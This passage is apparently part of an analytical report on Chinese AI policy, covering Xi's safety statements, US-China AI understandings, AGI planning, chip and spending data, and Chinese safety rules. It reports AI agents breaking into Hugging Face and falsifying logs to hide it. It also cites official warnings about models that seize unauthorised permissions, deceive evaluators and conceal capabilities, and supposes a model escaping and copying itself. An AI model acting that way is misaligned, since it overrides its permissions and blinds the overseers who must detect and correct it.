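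Xiaomeng Lu of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group focuses more on where the warning appeared in the speech. Chinese leaders used to mention AI safety at the bottom of a list, if at all, but Xi gave it a prominent place. She attributes the change to the progress of Chinese models. When the models lagged behind the frontier, officials thought they could regulate applications and deal with the dangers of the underlying models later. Now that the models are close to the frontier, she thinks Beijing has more reason to show foreign governments and customers that it shares their concerns.

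Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic", and her explanation fits either. As models improve, a leader might speak up out of worry that an accident is becoming more likely, or merely to reassure buyers because Chinese companies have more to sell. The January speech is slight evidence of worry, because its audience, the Politburo, does not need reassuring about Chinese products.

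Kendra Schaefer, who directs research on technology policy at Trivium China, expects tighter rules as a result, with more tests of what a model can do before a company may release it. But she notes that Xi again supported open-source AI, although the largest models are becoming too expensive to give away and too powerful to release without risk. She sees a chance for China to make much of the world dependent on its technology, since the United States offers few cheap open alternatives.

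These two policies are in tension. Once a company publishes the trained parameters of an open-weight model, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and neither the company nor any government can recall it. Xi called for better safeguards against loss of control in the same week that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model. The announcement coincided with the conference, and DigiChina's editors thought the timing looked coordinated.

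The warning required little sacrifice, so it gives foreigners only weak evidence that China's leadership would stop a dangerous system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leadership willing to stop such a system has a 90% chance of giving this kind of speech, and one that would press on has a 75% chance, because it too wants customers and a good reputation. Hearing the speech should then raise a listener's belief that the leadership is cautious from 50% to about 55%. The warning matters more inside China, where officials will use it to justify budgets, tests and delays. A clear restriction on powerful open-weight models would be much stronger evidence, since Chinese companies would lose users abroad. Arcesati mentions press reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to such models, but she cannot tell whether the motive is safety or fear of leaking know-how.

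### Promises to Washington

Joe Biden and Xi made the first shared commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, at their last meeting while Biden was president. They affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even one agreed sentence was progress, because official talks on AI in Geneva that May had ended without a joint statement.

The promise was probably sincere, but it required neither government to change anything. The United States had already declared such a policy for its own arsenal in 2022, and a Party that insists on personal command of its armed forces has no wish to let software launch missiles. The two presidents provided no way to check compliance. They also left out the systems that warn of an attack and recommend a response, and AI in those systems could mislead a leader even if he makes the final decision himself. "Nuclear policy and military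 AI" considers whether the PLA's conduct matches the promise.

Trump and Xi went further at their Washington summit in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel through which each government can contact the other about a serious AI incident. The White House calls the subject of the dialogue "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. It did not explain which incidents would count or what either side would have to disclose.

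VOA, the American government's foreign broadcaster, asked specialists what such a channel would need. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gets into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would reserve the channel for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says that anything involving the command of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

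The channel will become a hard-to-fake sign of good faith only when somebody uses it. To report an accident at a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have to admit an embarrassment and reveal something about what its systems can do, which a government with a secret programme would find much harder than an honest one. There is reason to doubt that Beijing will use the channel. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined its request for a call. Both recent incidents that VOA describes involved OpenAI's agents. In one, nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Chinese companies may have had fewer such accidents or reported fewer.

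Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Three differing accounts of what they said about AI have come out.

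The Chinese account is the broadest. Global Times (2026), a Party newspaper that relied on Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That would cover a company's laboratory as well as an army, but the newspaper gives no reply from Trump to Xi's proposal. According to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, the Chinese readout also said that both sides promised more cooperation on AI. Washington had not yet published its own readout when that report appeared.

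The next day on American television, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described a narrower agreement. He said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him presenting this as a major achievement of the trip. The Global Times account contains nothing about military decisions.

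Trump spoke to reporters on the same day as Bessent, saying that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi were therefore going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American radio network NPR, found no announcement of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), published on the day of the summit, had described the two leaders as disagreeing. Trump's positions are compatible if he accepts limits he negotiates with Xi alone but refuses those an international body would set.

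The Chinese and American versions would apply to different situations. If a model escaped from a company's servers and began copying itself across the internet, it would violate Xi's principle, but Bessent's would not apply because no military decision was involved. An officer who approved hundreds of targets a minute on a computer's advice would satisfy Bessent's wording but might not satisfy Xi's, depending on what "control" means.

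No text yet specifies which military operations are "major", or whether a person must approve each strike or only the start of a campaign. None specifies whether a cyberattack counts, whether the guardrails would bind companies that train new models, or how either country would detect a violation.

Beijing also had an obvious reason to be agreeable. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had issued rules restricting remote access to advanced chips, and more restrictions looked likely. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Trump was "Xi's best option" for stopping the escalation. A few friendly sentences about AI safety were an easy way to please Trump, who wanted results from his trip. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, expected no substantive change from summits of this kind.

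Even if these promises were strict and verified, they would do little to prevent domination, because requiring a person to order an attack does not limit which attacks that person may order. Beijing could use a lead in AI to coerce its neighbours without Xi breaking any part of the Shenzhen understanding. The promises address the danger that machines start or widen a war that nobody chose, which both governments have an interest in preventing.

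Xi and Trump plan to meet again in mid-December at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies. A text published there that defined its terms and included some way to check compliance would be worth more than everything the two have said about AI so far.

### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

Xi has asked for rules, monitoring and emergency plans, but he has not asked anyone to slow down in any of these speeches. In 2025 he told the Politburo to "redouble our efforts" and win superiority in AI. He made the same point more gently in Shanghai with his image of the horse, which he wants to be both steady and fast. *China Daily* responded with suspicion to Amodei's September proposal for slower progress. The newspaper does not speak for the Politburo, but nothing Xi has said contradicts that suspicion.

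The suspicion has some basis. In the interview in which he praised the Shenzhen understanding, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead over "dangerous" Chinese models and that the agreement would not affect the competition. In Shanghai, immediately after calling for human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, by which he evidently meant American limits on chips and technology. Triolo wrote in 2025 that Chinese leaders increasingly believed the United States meant to reach AGI first and use it to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could overcome all opposition. If they believe this, they will interpret a call for a pause from the United States, which is ahead, as a request that China stay behind.

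Refusing to slow down is therefore weak evidence of recklessness, because a government that feared losing control of AI, but feared American power more, would also refuse. The refusal still matters, since an accident in a hurried laboratory is just as dangerous if the people in charge worried about it beforehand. Xi has so far treated the danger as something to manage while developing AI at full speed, which partly answers Hanania's question of why Beijing has not tried to slow AI research.

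Beijing could give evidence that it is serious about controlling AI without accepting a general pause. It could delay a model that failed a safety test and publish the result, or offer to limit the largest training runs if the United States accepted the same limit. The delay would be stronger evidence, because a Chinese company would lose customers whatever Washington did, while an insincere government might offer the limit if it expected Washington to refuse.

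### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most concrete step in international AI policy has been to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat, the newsletter Geopolitechs (2025) reported. Delegates from 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, according to the Thai outlet MGR Online's *สี จิ้นผิง" จับมือ 29 ประเทศตั้งองค์กรความร่วมมือ AI โลก* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos.

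Xi presented the organisation as China's response to the wishes of developing countries, and promised them help. Over five years China will offer them 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, set up cooperation centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and help 30 countries use a Chinese system that warns of dangerous weather. The offer is small by the standards of Chinese diplomacy. The training places come to between seven and eight a year for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations.

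Schaefer calls the organisation a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and a way to bring poorer countries onto Chinese technology. She thinks the offer may appeal to governments that cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules they had no part in writing. But China's earlier attempts to found similar bodies have had little success, and she wants to see a broader membership before she believes in this one. ChinaTalk had noticed the same ambition in 2025, when Xi called AI an "international public good". He was talking about the benefits of spreading the technology, whereas AI safety scholars had used a similar phrase to mean that everyone gains when somebody prevents a disaster. ChinaTalk's cynical reading of Xi's phrase was that countries that worked with China would get a good deal.

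Like sales of surveillance equipment, all this supports the claim about spread but barely supports the one about coercion. Founding the organisation is also weak evidence of goodwill, because a government would do it to win friends and markets whether its aims were modest or large.

Xi promised in Shanghai that AI would not erode "the uniqueness of cultures of different countries". Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, suggests testing that promise against Taiwan's effort to build its own language model. The model uses traditional Chinese characters and the languages of Taiwan's ethnic minorities, and is meant to make Taiwan less dependent on Chinese data and models. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project.

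## Plans, spending and chips: is the state racing to general AI?

A government's spending and use of chips are harder to fake than its speeches. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought the first country to build it would overpower the rest, would quickly gather its best chips and engineers and accept losses elsewhere, while one that only found the idea promising would list AGI among its research topics. The term for general AI has appeared in Chinese policy documents since 2017, and specialists disagree about which of these views the documents reflect.

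### From the 2017 plan to the 15th Five-Year Plan

In July 2017 the State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The OECD's summary, *National New Generation AI Plan*, lists three goals: to keep level with competitors by 2020, to lead the world in some fields by 2025, and to become the "primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to ChinAI Archive, the output targets for the core AI industry were 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and more than 1 trillion in 2030.

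Analysts disagree on whether AGI was also a goal in 2017. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, quotes a line in the 2017 plan about mathematical models and theory for "data-driven general artificial intelligence", but later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the 2026 plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The confusion arises because the Chinese term can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". Under the second reading, the line in the 2017 plan sets a research topic for mathematicians, not a goal of building a machine as capable as a person.

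In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo stressed the development of general AI and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. ChinaTalk points out that the *People's Daily* explained the term a couple of months later by contrasting specialised AI with AI that can do many tasks, and described the latter as still in its early stages. An official who relied on that article would have thought of chatbots rather than superintelligence.

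In August 2025 the State Council launched AI Plus, a programme to put AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and foreign cooperation. The State Council wants more than 70% of the country to be using new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. By 2035 it wants China to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". It's unclear what the percentages measure. If AI-enabled phones count as smart devices, ordinary phone sales could meet much of the target.

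The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, sets policy until 2030. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the plan's sentence on general AI: 鼓励多模态、智能体、具身智能、群体智能等技术创新，探索通用人工智能发展路径. It says the state will encourage innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), AI agents, embodied AI (mostly robots) and swarm intelligence, and will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The post complains that general AI gets less than half a sentence in the 140-page document.

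William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think the argument about translation is a distraction. In an interview with The Diplomat, they say their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the Chinese and English terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. But in an endnote to a 2025 study, they accept that translators sometimes render the Chinese term as "general-purpose" AI, depending on context, and say this matches their experience.

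The context in 2026 slightly favours Hannas and Chang. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter from Concordia AI, notes that the planners separately ask for "general-purpose large models" alongside models for particular industries. Such models were already on sale all over China, so the sentence telling scientists to explore paths towards general AI probably refers to something more capable. Even so, "explore" is a mild verb in a plan that elsewhere tells officials to accelerate things. Concordia AI thinks it implies neither a near date nor confidence in any one method.

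A commenter under the LessWrong post gives a better reason to take the half-sentence seriously, arguing that five-year plans usually feed into the criteria for promoting provincial leaders, so an ambitious governor can be expected to do something about every line. But provinces can measure some lines much more easily than others. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the AI plan of a city-province of about 32 million people, opens with 2030 targets, including more than 250 billion yuan of output from the core "intelligent economy" and the same 90% adoption rate as the national programme.

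### The case for a state AGI programme

Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on open Chinese sources, and his colleagues have tried to look past slogans to what Chinese scientists do. For CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), the team listed a dozen areas in which it thought AI fell short of human thought, such as memory, planning, common sense and self-awareness. It searched journal databases and the internet for these topics in Chinese and English, and experts picked the relevant papers. The team then used the authors' names, subject codes and funding codes to find more, merged the results and judged their quality. This left 850 papers from 2018 to 2022, by more than 2,000 authors. Five institutions in Beijing accounted for about 70% of them.

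The researchers conclude that China's claim to be working towards AGI is genuine. They also warn that their sample does not represent Chinese AI research as a whole, because they excluded thousands of papers on topics such as self-driving cars, drones and face recognition. The remaining papers show that capable people in China study memory and planning in machines, but not that they do so more than Americans, since the researchers ran no similar search for another country. The papers also provide little evidence of how highly the state ranks this work. Only 61 of the 850 papers discuss AGI as such.

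A later study, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), examines whether Chinese scientists want a different route to general AI. Keyword searches produced 78 papers. The lead analyst rejected 15 as off topic, a specialist read the other 63, and the study lists 24 as examples. Several of these, such as a survey of why language models invent facts, could have come from any laboratory that works on chatbots. The statements by senior scientists are better evidence. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), compares building bigger language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Hannas and colleagues argue that American companies focus almost entirely on language models, while the Chinese state also funds brain-inspired and embodied AI as a hedge in case language models stop improving.

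BIGAI is the best evidence that some of this money is meant for AGI in the strong sense. Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed it when it opened in 2020. CSET's study of the institute reports that it has recruited some 30 leading scientists from American and British universities. The study also reports that Zhu told high-level state bodies the project mattered as much as "two bombs, one satellite", the crash programme that developed nuclear weapons and launched a satellite for Mao's China. But Zhu was pitching to his funders, and nobody has shown that they accepted the comparison. The Chinese models that worry Washington are all large language models built by companies rather than by BIGAI.

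*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a city-scale trial. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Huawei are putting AI into Wuhan's factories and laboratories. A Peking University institute, with Zhu as chief scientist, is building a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of simulated people. The developers hope AI will become more general by learning from real activity and from the simulation, while city officials use the results to anticipate problems and monitor people's movements.

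The computing power looks modest for such a goal. By September 2024 Wuhan's AI Computing Center had a capacity of 400 petaflops, or 400 thousand trillion calculations a second. If that figure refers to the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, about 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips would match it on paper, at a time when American companies were assembling clusters of 100,000. A research group could still discover something important with that much computing power, but a government in a hurry would surely have given it more. The simulator is better evidence for the claim about permanence, since its designers advertise it as a tool for governing people.

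Johnson makes the case most broadly. He lists local programmes with general AI in their titles, including Beijing's 2023 measures, a three-year plan in Anhui and an April 2025 scheme in Shanghai. He also treats AI Plus as proof that AGI has reached the core of national strategy, although none of the phrases he quotes from it contains the term. Some of his examples suggest the weaker meaning. Inner Mongolia's December 2023 contest, which drew over 120 firms, was called the "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation *Application* Competition" and came with a centre for combining general AI with industry.

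### The case that adoption comes first

Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy* for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that Beijing wants AI throughout its economy as soon as possible and regards AGI as a distant prospect. His main evidence is the April 2025 Politburo session, which the state broadcaster headlined with an appeal to keep AI "application-oriented". *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by the Cambridge AI-risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, reaches a similar view and warns that American talk of a race could start one. The Wire China contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, adds that officials want AI uses they can monitor and steer.

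DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the five-year plan mostly agrees. Johanna Costigan notes that general AI appears in the plan but not in the government's 2026 work report, which sets out the year's tasks. She infers that officials consider it worth researching but not urgent. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. He also sees more signs of a race than the other contributors do, because the planners write of winning "the strategic initiative" and borrow military language about storming fortified positions. But those phrases apply to AI and chips broadly, and American officials write in much the same way.

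The newest guidance also suggests that the leadership does not expect AGI soon. In October 2026 the Party leadership and State Council issued 19 measures on technology and industry. VOA reports that they include a wider AI Plus programme, monitoring and emergency systems, and steps to discourage speculative or duplicated investment. A government that expected AGI soon would probably tolerate much duplication, as Washington does when several American companies build rival data centres.

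Johnson argues that adoption and frontier research support each other, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other. This is reasonable up to a point, since selling AI to factories brings in revenue that pays for training. But his argument would also make his thesis nearly impossible to refute, because almost any spending on AI would count in its favour. Cases where the two goals conflict are more useful, and in China they conflict over money and chips.

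Adoption may also be going less well than officials would like. A *Foreign Affairs* article that Minval Politika, an Azerbaijani news site, summarised in late 2026 argues that the United States leads in adoption too. After DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, many Chinese hospitals and local governments announced that they were using its model. Analysts later found that the use was shallow, and that the model often ran on a stand-alone machine not connected to the institution's other software. Some small hospitals had no system to collect the data the model needed. Even adoption, the government's first priority in AI, has run into ordinary obstacles, which is a reason for caution about plans that mention something much harder.

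### Money and computing power

State support for AI is large but scattered. ChinaTalk presents the figures known in early 2025 as a debate between a believer in the race and a sceptic, and judges that the sceptic won. The Bank of China had promised 1 trillion yuan over five years, or about $28 billion a year, in loans, equity and other finance for the whole AI industry, including new materials and low-altitude aircraft. The state's third semiconductor fund held $47 billion, which military and economic worries would justify even without AGI as a goal. The industry ministry did fund "AGI" by name, but the projects it described were data centres of 1,024 chips, and the same funding round covered the metaverse.

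Companies spend far more than this, and their spending has grown quickly since. OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국* ("America Puts AI on Trial, China Sends It to Work"), a South Korean report from late 2026, gives these figures:

- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, took out a loan of $29.6 billion as it prepared to raise its capital spending to as much as $70 billion.
- Tencent invested 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter alone, 176% more than a year earlier.
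- Alibaba decided to sell HK$80 billion of new shares, about $10 billion, and put all of it into AI infrastructure.

Tom's Hardware put the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion. Adding ByteDance's ceiling for the year, four times Tencent's quarterly spending, and a third of Alibaba's older three-year promise of 380 billion yuan gives a rough total of under $120 billion for the three Chinese companies, or about a sixth of the American figure. The comparison could easily be off by a third in either direction. ByteDance may not reach its ceiling, Alibaba has probably raised its plans, and the American figure includes warehouses and other buildings unrelated to AI. Power and construction also cost less in China, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

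Private spending on this scale also suggests that companies, more than the state, are racing to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, says AGI is the company's ultimate goal, and DeepSeek's founder says much the same. Charles Sun of Yale, in the DigiChina forum, writes that the state "is not directing firms to build specific models", which is hard to reconcile with Johnson's "single, state-directed project". The state instead uses price incentives. The finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20% cheaper when public bodies compare bids, and subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese chips.

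Estimates of total computing capacity are poor. Epoch AI, an American research group that measures AI progress, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%, but its dataset covered only a small part of them. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate says that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000, but that companies and local governments scattered them among small and often half-idle data centres.

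Beijing is trying to reduce the waste. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that the five-year plan restrains local governments from building more such centres, pushes companies towards the big cloud providers, and extends a national network that sends work to machines with spare capacity. Only about 28% of companies use the cloud, against roughly 60% in the United States. Such a network suits many small jobs, but distant data centres are bad at training a frontier model, which requires thousands of chips side by side, constantly exchanging data. Paul Triolo notes in the same forum that the planners will also "explore" ultra-large clusters. If the state pays for one and reserves it for a single laboratory, the case that it is racing to general AI will become much stronger.

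### The chips Beijing turned away

The clearest conflict between speed and other goals came over Nvidia's chips. In April 2025 the United States stopped sales of the H20, a weakened chip designed for the Chinese market, but reversed the decision that summer. China's Cyberspace Administration then summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws, and officials urged companies to buy Chinese chips instead. In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow sales of the far stronger H200. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had orders to keep it out, and later that month that Beijing had approved purchases by a few large companies. These reports relied on unnamed sources, and outsiders do not know how many chips Beijing has let in.

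Few leaders who expected a decisive race to end within two or three years would refuse H200s. Chinese laboratories say that they lack computing power, and every month without the chips slows them down. The most natural explanation is that Beijing values an independent chip industry more than faster progress now. If Alibaba and ByteDance buy from Nvidia, Huawei and its smaller rivals lose the orders they need to improve, and Washington keeps the power to cut off supplies later. Refusing the chips makes sense for a government that thinks the contest will last decades. The refusal is therefore strong evidence that Beijing is not running a short race, but little evidence against the view that it is running a long one.

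The sacrifice may have been smaller than it looked, because Chinese companies rent foreign chips abroad and smugglers bring in others. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an American commentary, asserts that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up with Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has told Congress that his company broke no trade laws. Officials also limited the loss by letting a few favoured companies buy the H200, which suggests that they tried to protect both the chipmakers and the best laboratories.

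Beijing also treats AI researchers as a national asset. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and scientists to avoid travelling to the United States, and other reports said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. Officials apparently feared that researchers would reveal secrets or that Washington would detain them for leverage. Such controls are what a government racing to AGI would want, but China has long restricted travel by officials and employees of state companies, so they show only that the Party now worries about people who work in AI too. Moving researchers out of their companies and into one state laboratory would be much stronger evidence of a race, but nobody has reported that.

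### How far behind Chinese models are

Every model at the technical frontier since 2023 has been American. According to Minval Politika's summary, an October 2026 *Foreign Policy* article cites Epoch AI's finding that the best Chinese models trail the leading American ones by only a few months. The article names Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, has admitted that his company's model is behind the leading foreign models.

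Scores on a single date can make the gap between Chinese and American models look wider than a lag in months does. On the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks, GLM-5.3 scored 45 and Kimi K3 scored 44 in September 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. VentureBeat reported a score of 39 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. A lag in months is the time since an American model first reached the Chinese score, so a short lag can mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. American laboratories also keep some models unreleased, so the true lag may be longer than the public one.

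Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations throughout the past year have shown Chinese models months behind, while people in Washington kept saying that China was catching up or about to win. She blames several habits, including treating Chinese ambitions as achievements and single examples as typical. Some readers have interpreted the Wuhan trial in a way that illustrates both habits.

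Following closely is also easier than leading. Chinese developers can read American papers and see which products succeed, and American companies accuse them of "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a better one. None of this helps a laboratory that is already in the lead. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years might be decisive. To gain one, China would have to go from several months behind to at least a year ahead, with a fraction of the chips. That could happen if the American companies' method stopped working and another, such as BIGAI's, succeeded, but nothing measured so far suggests that it is happening.

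### Why give the models away?

Many of China's strongest models have open weights, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's models. This would be a strange policy for a state that wanted to overpower others through a lead in AI, because releasing a model's weights gives its capabilities to the United States, Taiwan and every other government that state might want to coerce.

Companies have good commercial reasons to release their models openly. Sun calls DeepSeek's releases a rational bet for a company short of computing power, because others can bear the cost of running the model while DeepSeek competes on efficiency. A little-known laboratory also gains users and a reputation it could not buy. The state approves, as Premier Li Qiang showed when his work report for 2026 praised Chinese models for leading the world's open-source community, but its support came after the companies had begun.

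Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, thinks Beijing is seeking dominance through cheap models, which would give China influence if they became the default in much of the world, even though the best model is American. Usage data gives this view some support. OhmyNews reports that in the week to 12 October DeepSeek handled 35% of the text processed by the 20 busiest models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. But customers still spend more on American models, and OpenRouter exaggerates China's share of the whole market because it attracts developers looking for low prices.

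A government that runs DeepSeek's model on its own computers can keep running it after a quarrel with China, because Beijing cannot switch it off. That government is less exposed to coercion than one that depends on an American or Chinese company's servers. Open models can still carry the Party's version of history to foreign users and create a market for Huawei's chips and Alibaba's cloud, which is the kind of influence the claim about spread describes. Openness also makes an accident harder to contain.

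The policy may not last. It suits companies that are behind, because they have little to lose by giving away their models when a rival already sells better ones. Chorzempa notes that nothing in the five-year plan prevents a company such as Alibaba from closing its models. If Chinese laboratories took the lead and kept giving away their best work, that would be strong evidence against a wish to dominate, much stronger than giving it away while behind.

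### Wanting AGI, and wanting to dominate with it

China is seeking AGI in the sense that several of its richest companies say they are and spend accordingly, and the state funds institutes dedicated to it. Hannas and his colleagues are right that this effort is real, and dismissing it as a translator's mistake goes too far. The evidence that the state is racing to AGI is much weaker. The plans mention general AI in only half a sentence, the money goes to the whole industry, the chips are scattered across the country, and officials have turned away better ones. A large secret project would also be harder to hide than memoranda to the Politburo, because a cluster of several hundred thousand chips needs a power supply that satellites can see, and the project would take engineers away from companies that foreigners watch closely. A smaller one, perhaps inside the military, could escape notice,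 but it would have much less computing power than the American laboratories it was trying to beat.

Seeking domination through AGI would be a further step, and China's plans and spending show almost no sign of it. CSET reads the 2017 plan as treating general AI as a key to dominating world AI, but "dominating" here refers to leading an industry. Chinese planners expect AI to raise productivity, offset an ageing population, reduce dependence on foreign suppliers and win customers abroad. They also expect it to help them govern, which gives Chinese citizens much more reason to worry than people in other countries. None of this shows what Beijing would do if a Chinese company unexpectedly built AGI first. Even if the leadership had never planned to coerce anyone with AGI, it could quickly take over the company, which would have little protection under Chinese law.

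## Rules for AI and safety practice in Chinese companies

China began to regulate AI services in 2022, before most other governments, and has kept adding rules since. Most concern the content that AI services provide to the public. Rules about a model's capabilities, such as the ability to break into a hospital's computers or copy itself to another machine, are newer and mostly voluntary.

### What a chatbot must pass before release

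The algorithm registry dates from March 2022. A company whose recommendation algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people must send the Cyberspace Administration a description and a self-assessment within ten working days of launching the service. The regulation behind the registry also lets users switch off personalised recommendations, bars platforms from getting children addicted, and requires delivery companies to consider how their algorithms affect drivers' pay and hours. It targets political influence and consumer harm. It was written for news feeds and shopping apps, so it doesn't address dangerous capabilities.

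The generative AI measures, in force since August 2023, are closer to a licensing system. If a chatbot could influence public opinion, as nearly every chatbot could, its maker must pass a security assessment and register before opening it to the public in mainland China. The chatbot's answers must respect "core socialist values" and not incite people to subvert the state. The measures also give consumers some protection through rules on discrimination, privacy and intellectual property.

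In 2024 TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration, turned these demands into tests. A company must prepare at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, eight of which concern socialist values. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a chatbot that refuses all political questions also fails. The 31 risks do not include a model's ability to hack, design a pathogen or deceive its operators. A national standard on the same subject, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025.

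These reviews apply only to public services, so a company may train a model and use it internally without passing any of them. That makes sense for political content, because the public doesn't see the answers, but it leaves a large gap in protection against loss of control. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which a review of public services would not have covered.

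### Loss of control in the official framework

TC260 also wrote the main official text on dangerous AI, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee released the first version on 9 September 2024 to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). A revised version, Framework 2.0, followed a year later.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the changes in the revision, which covers nearly thirty risks, including terrorists who learn about biological weapons from AI and criminals who retrain open models for malicious purposes. An appendix lists human control as its first principle and calls for a control system at critical stages to "ensure that humans retain the final decision-making authority". The revision recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control"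 for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new aim of keeping technology under human control a "major leap" (China Daily, 2025).

The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer think it was written mainly for Chinese ministries and developers, which makes it better evidence of what officials believe than a speech to foreigners. The Cyberspace Administration launched it during China's annual cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly the following week would have been a better occasion for diplomacy. The first version also led to binding rules quite quickly. Four months after its release, TC260 published a list of the standards needed to apply it, and within another nine months some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. No rules on loss of control have followed as quickly.

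The latest text goes further. According to an October 2026 report by the news site Arab48, it warns of models that obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people evaluating them and hide what they can do. This is close to what Western researchers mean by misaligned AI, and closer than anything Xi has said in public. Such deception could also defeat the earlier remedy, since an emergency switch is useful only if somebody notices that the model is misbehaving.

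### The Cybersecurity Law, AI companions and agents

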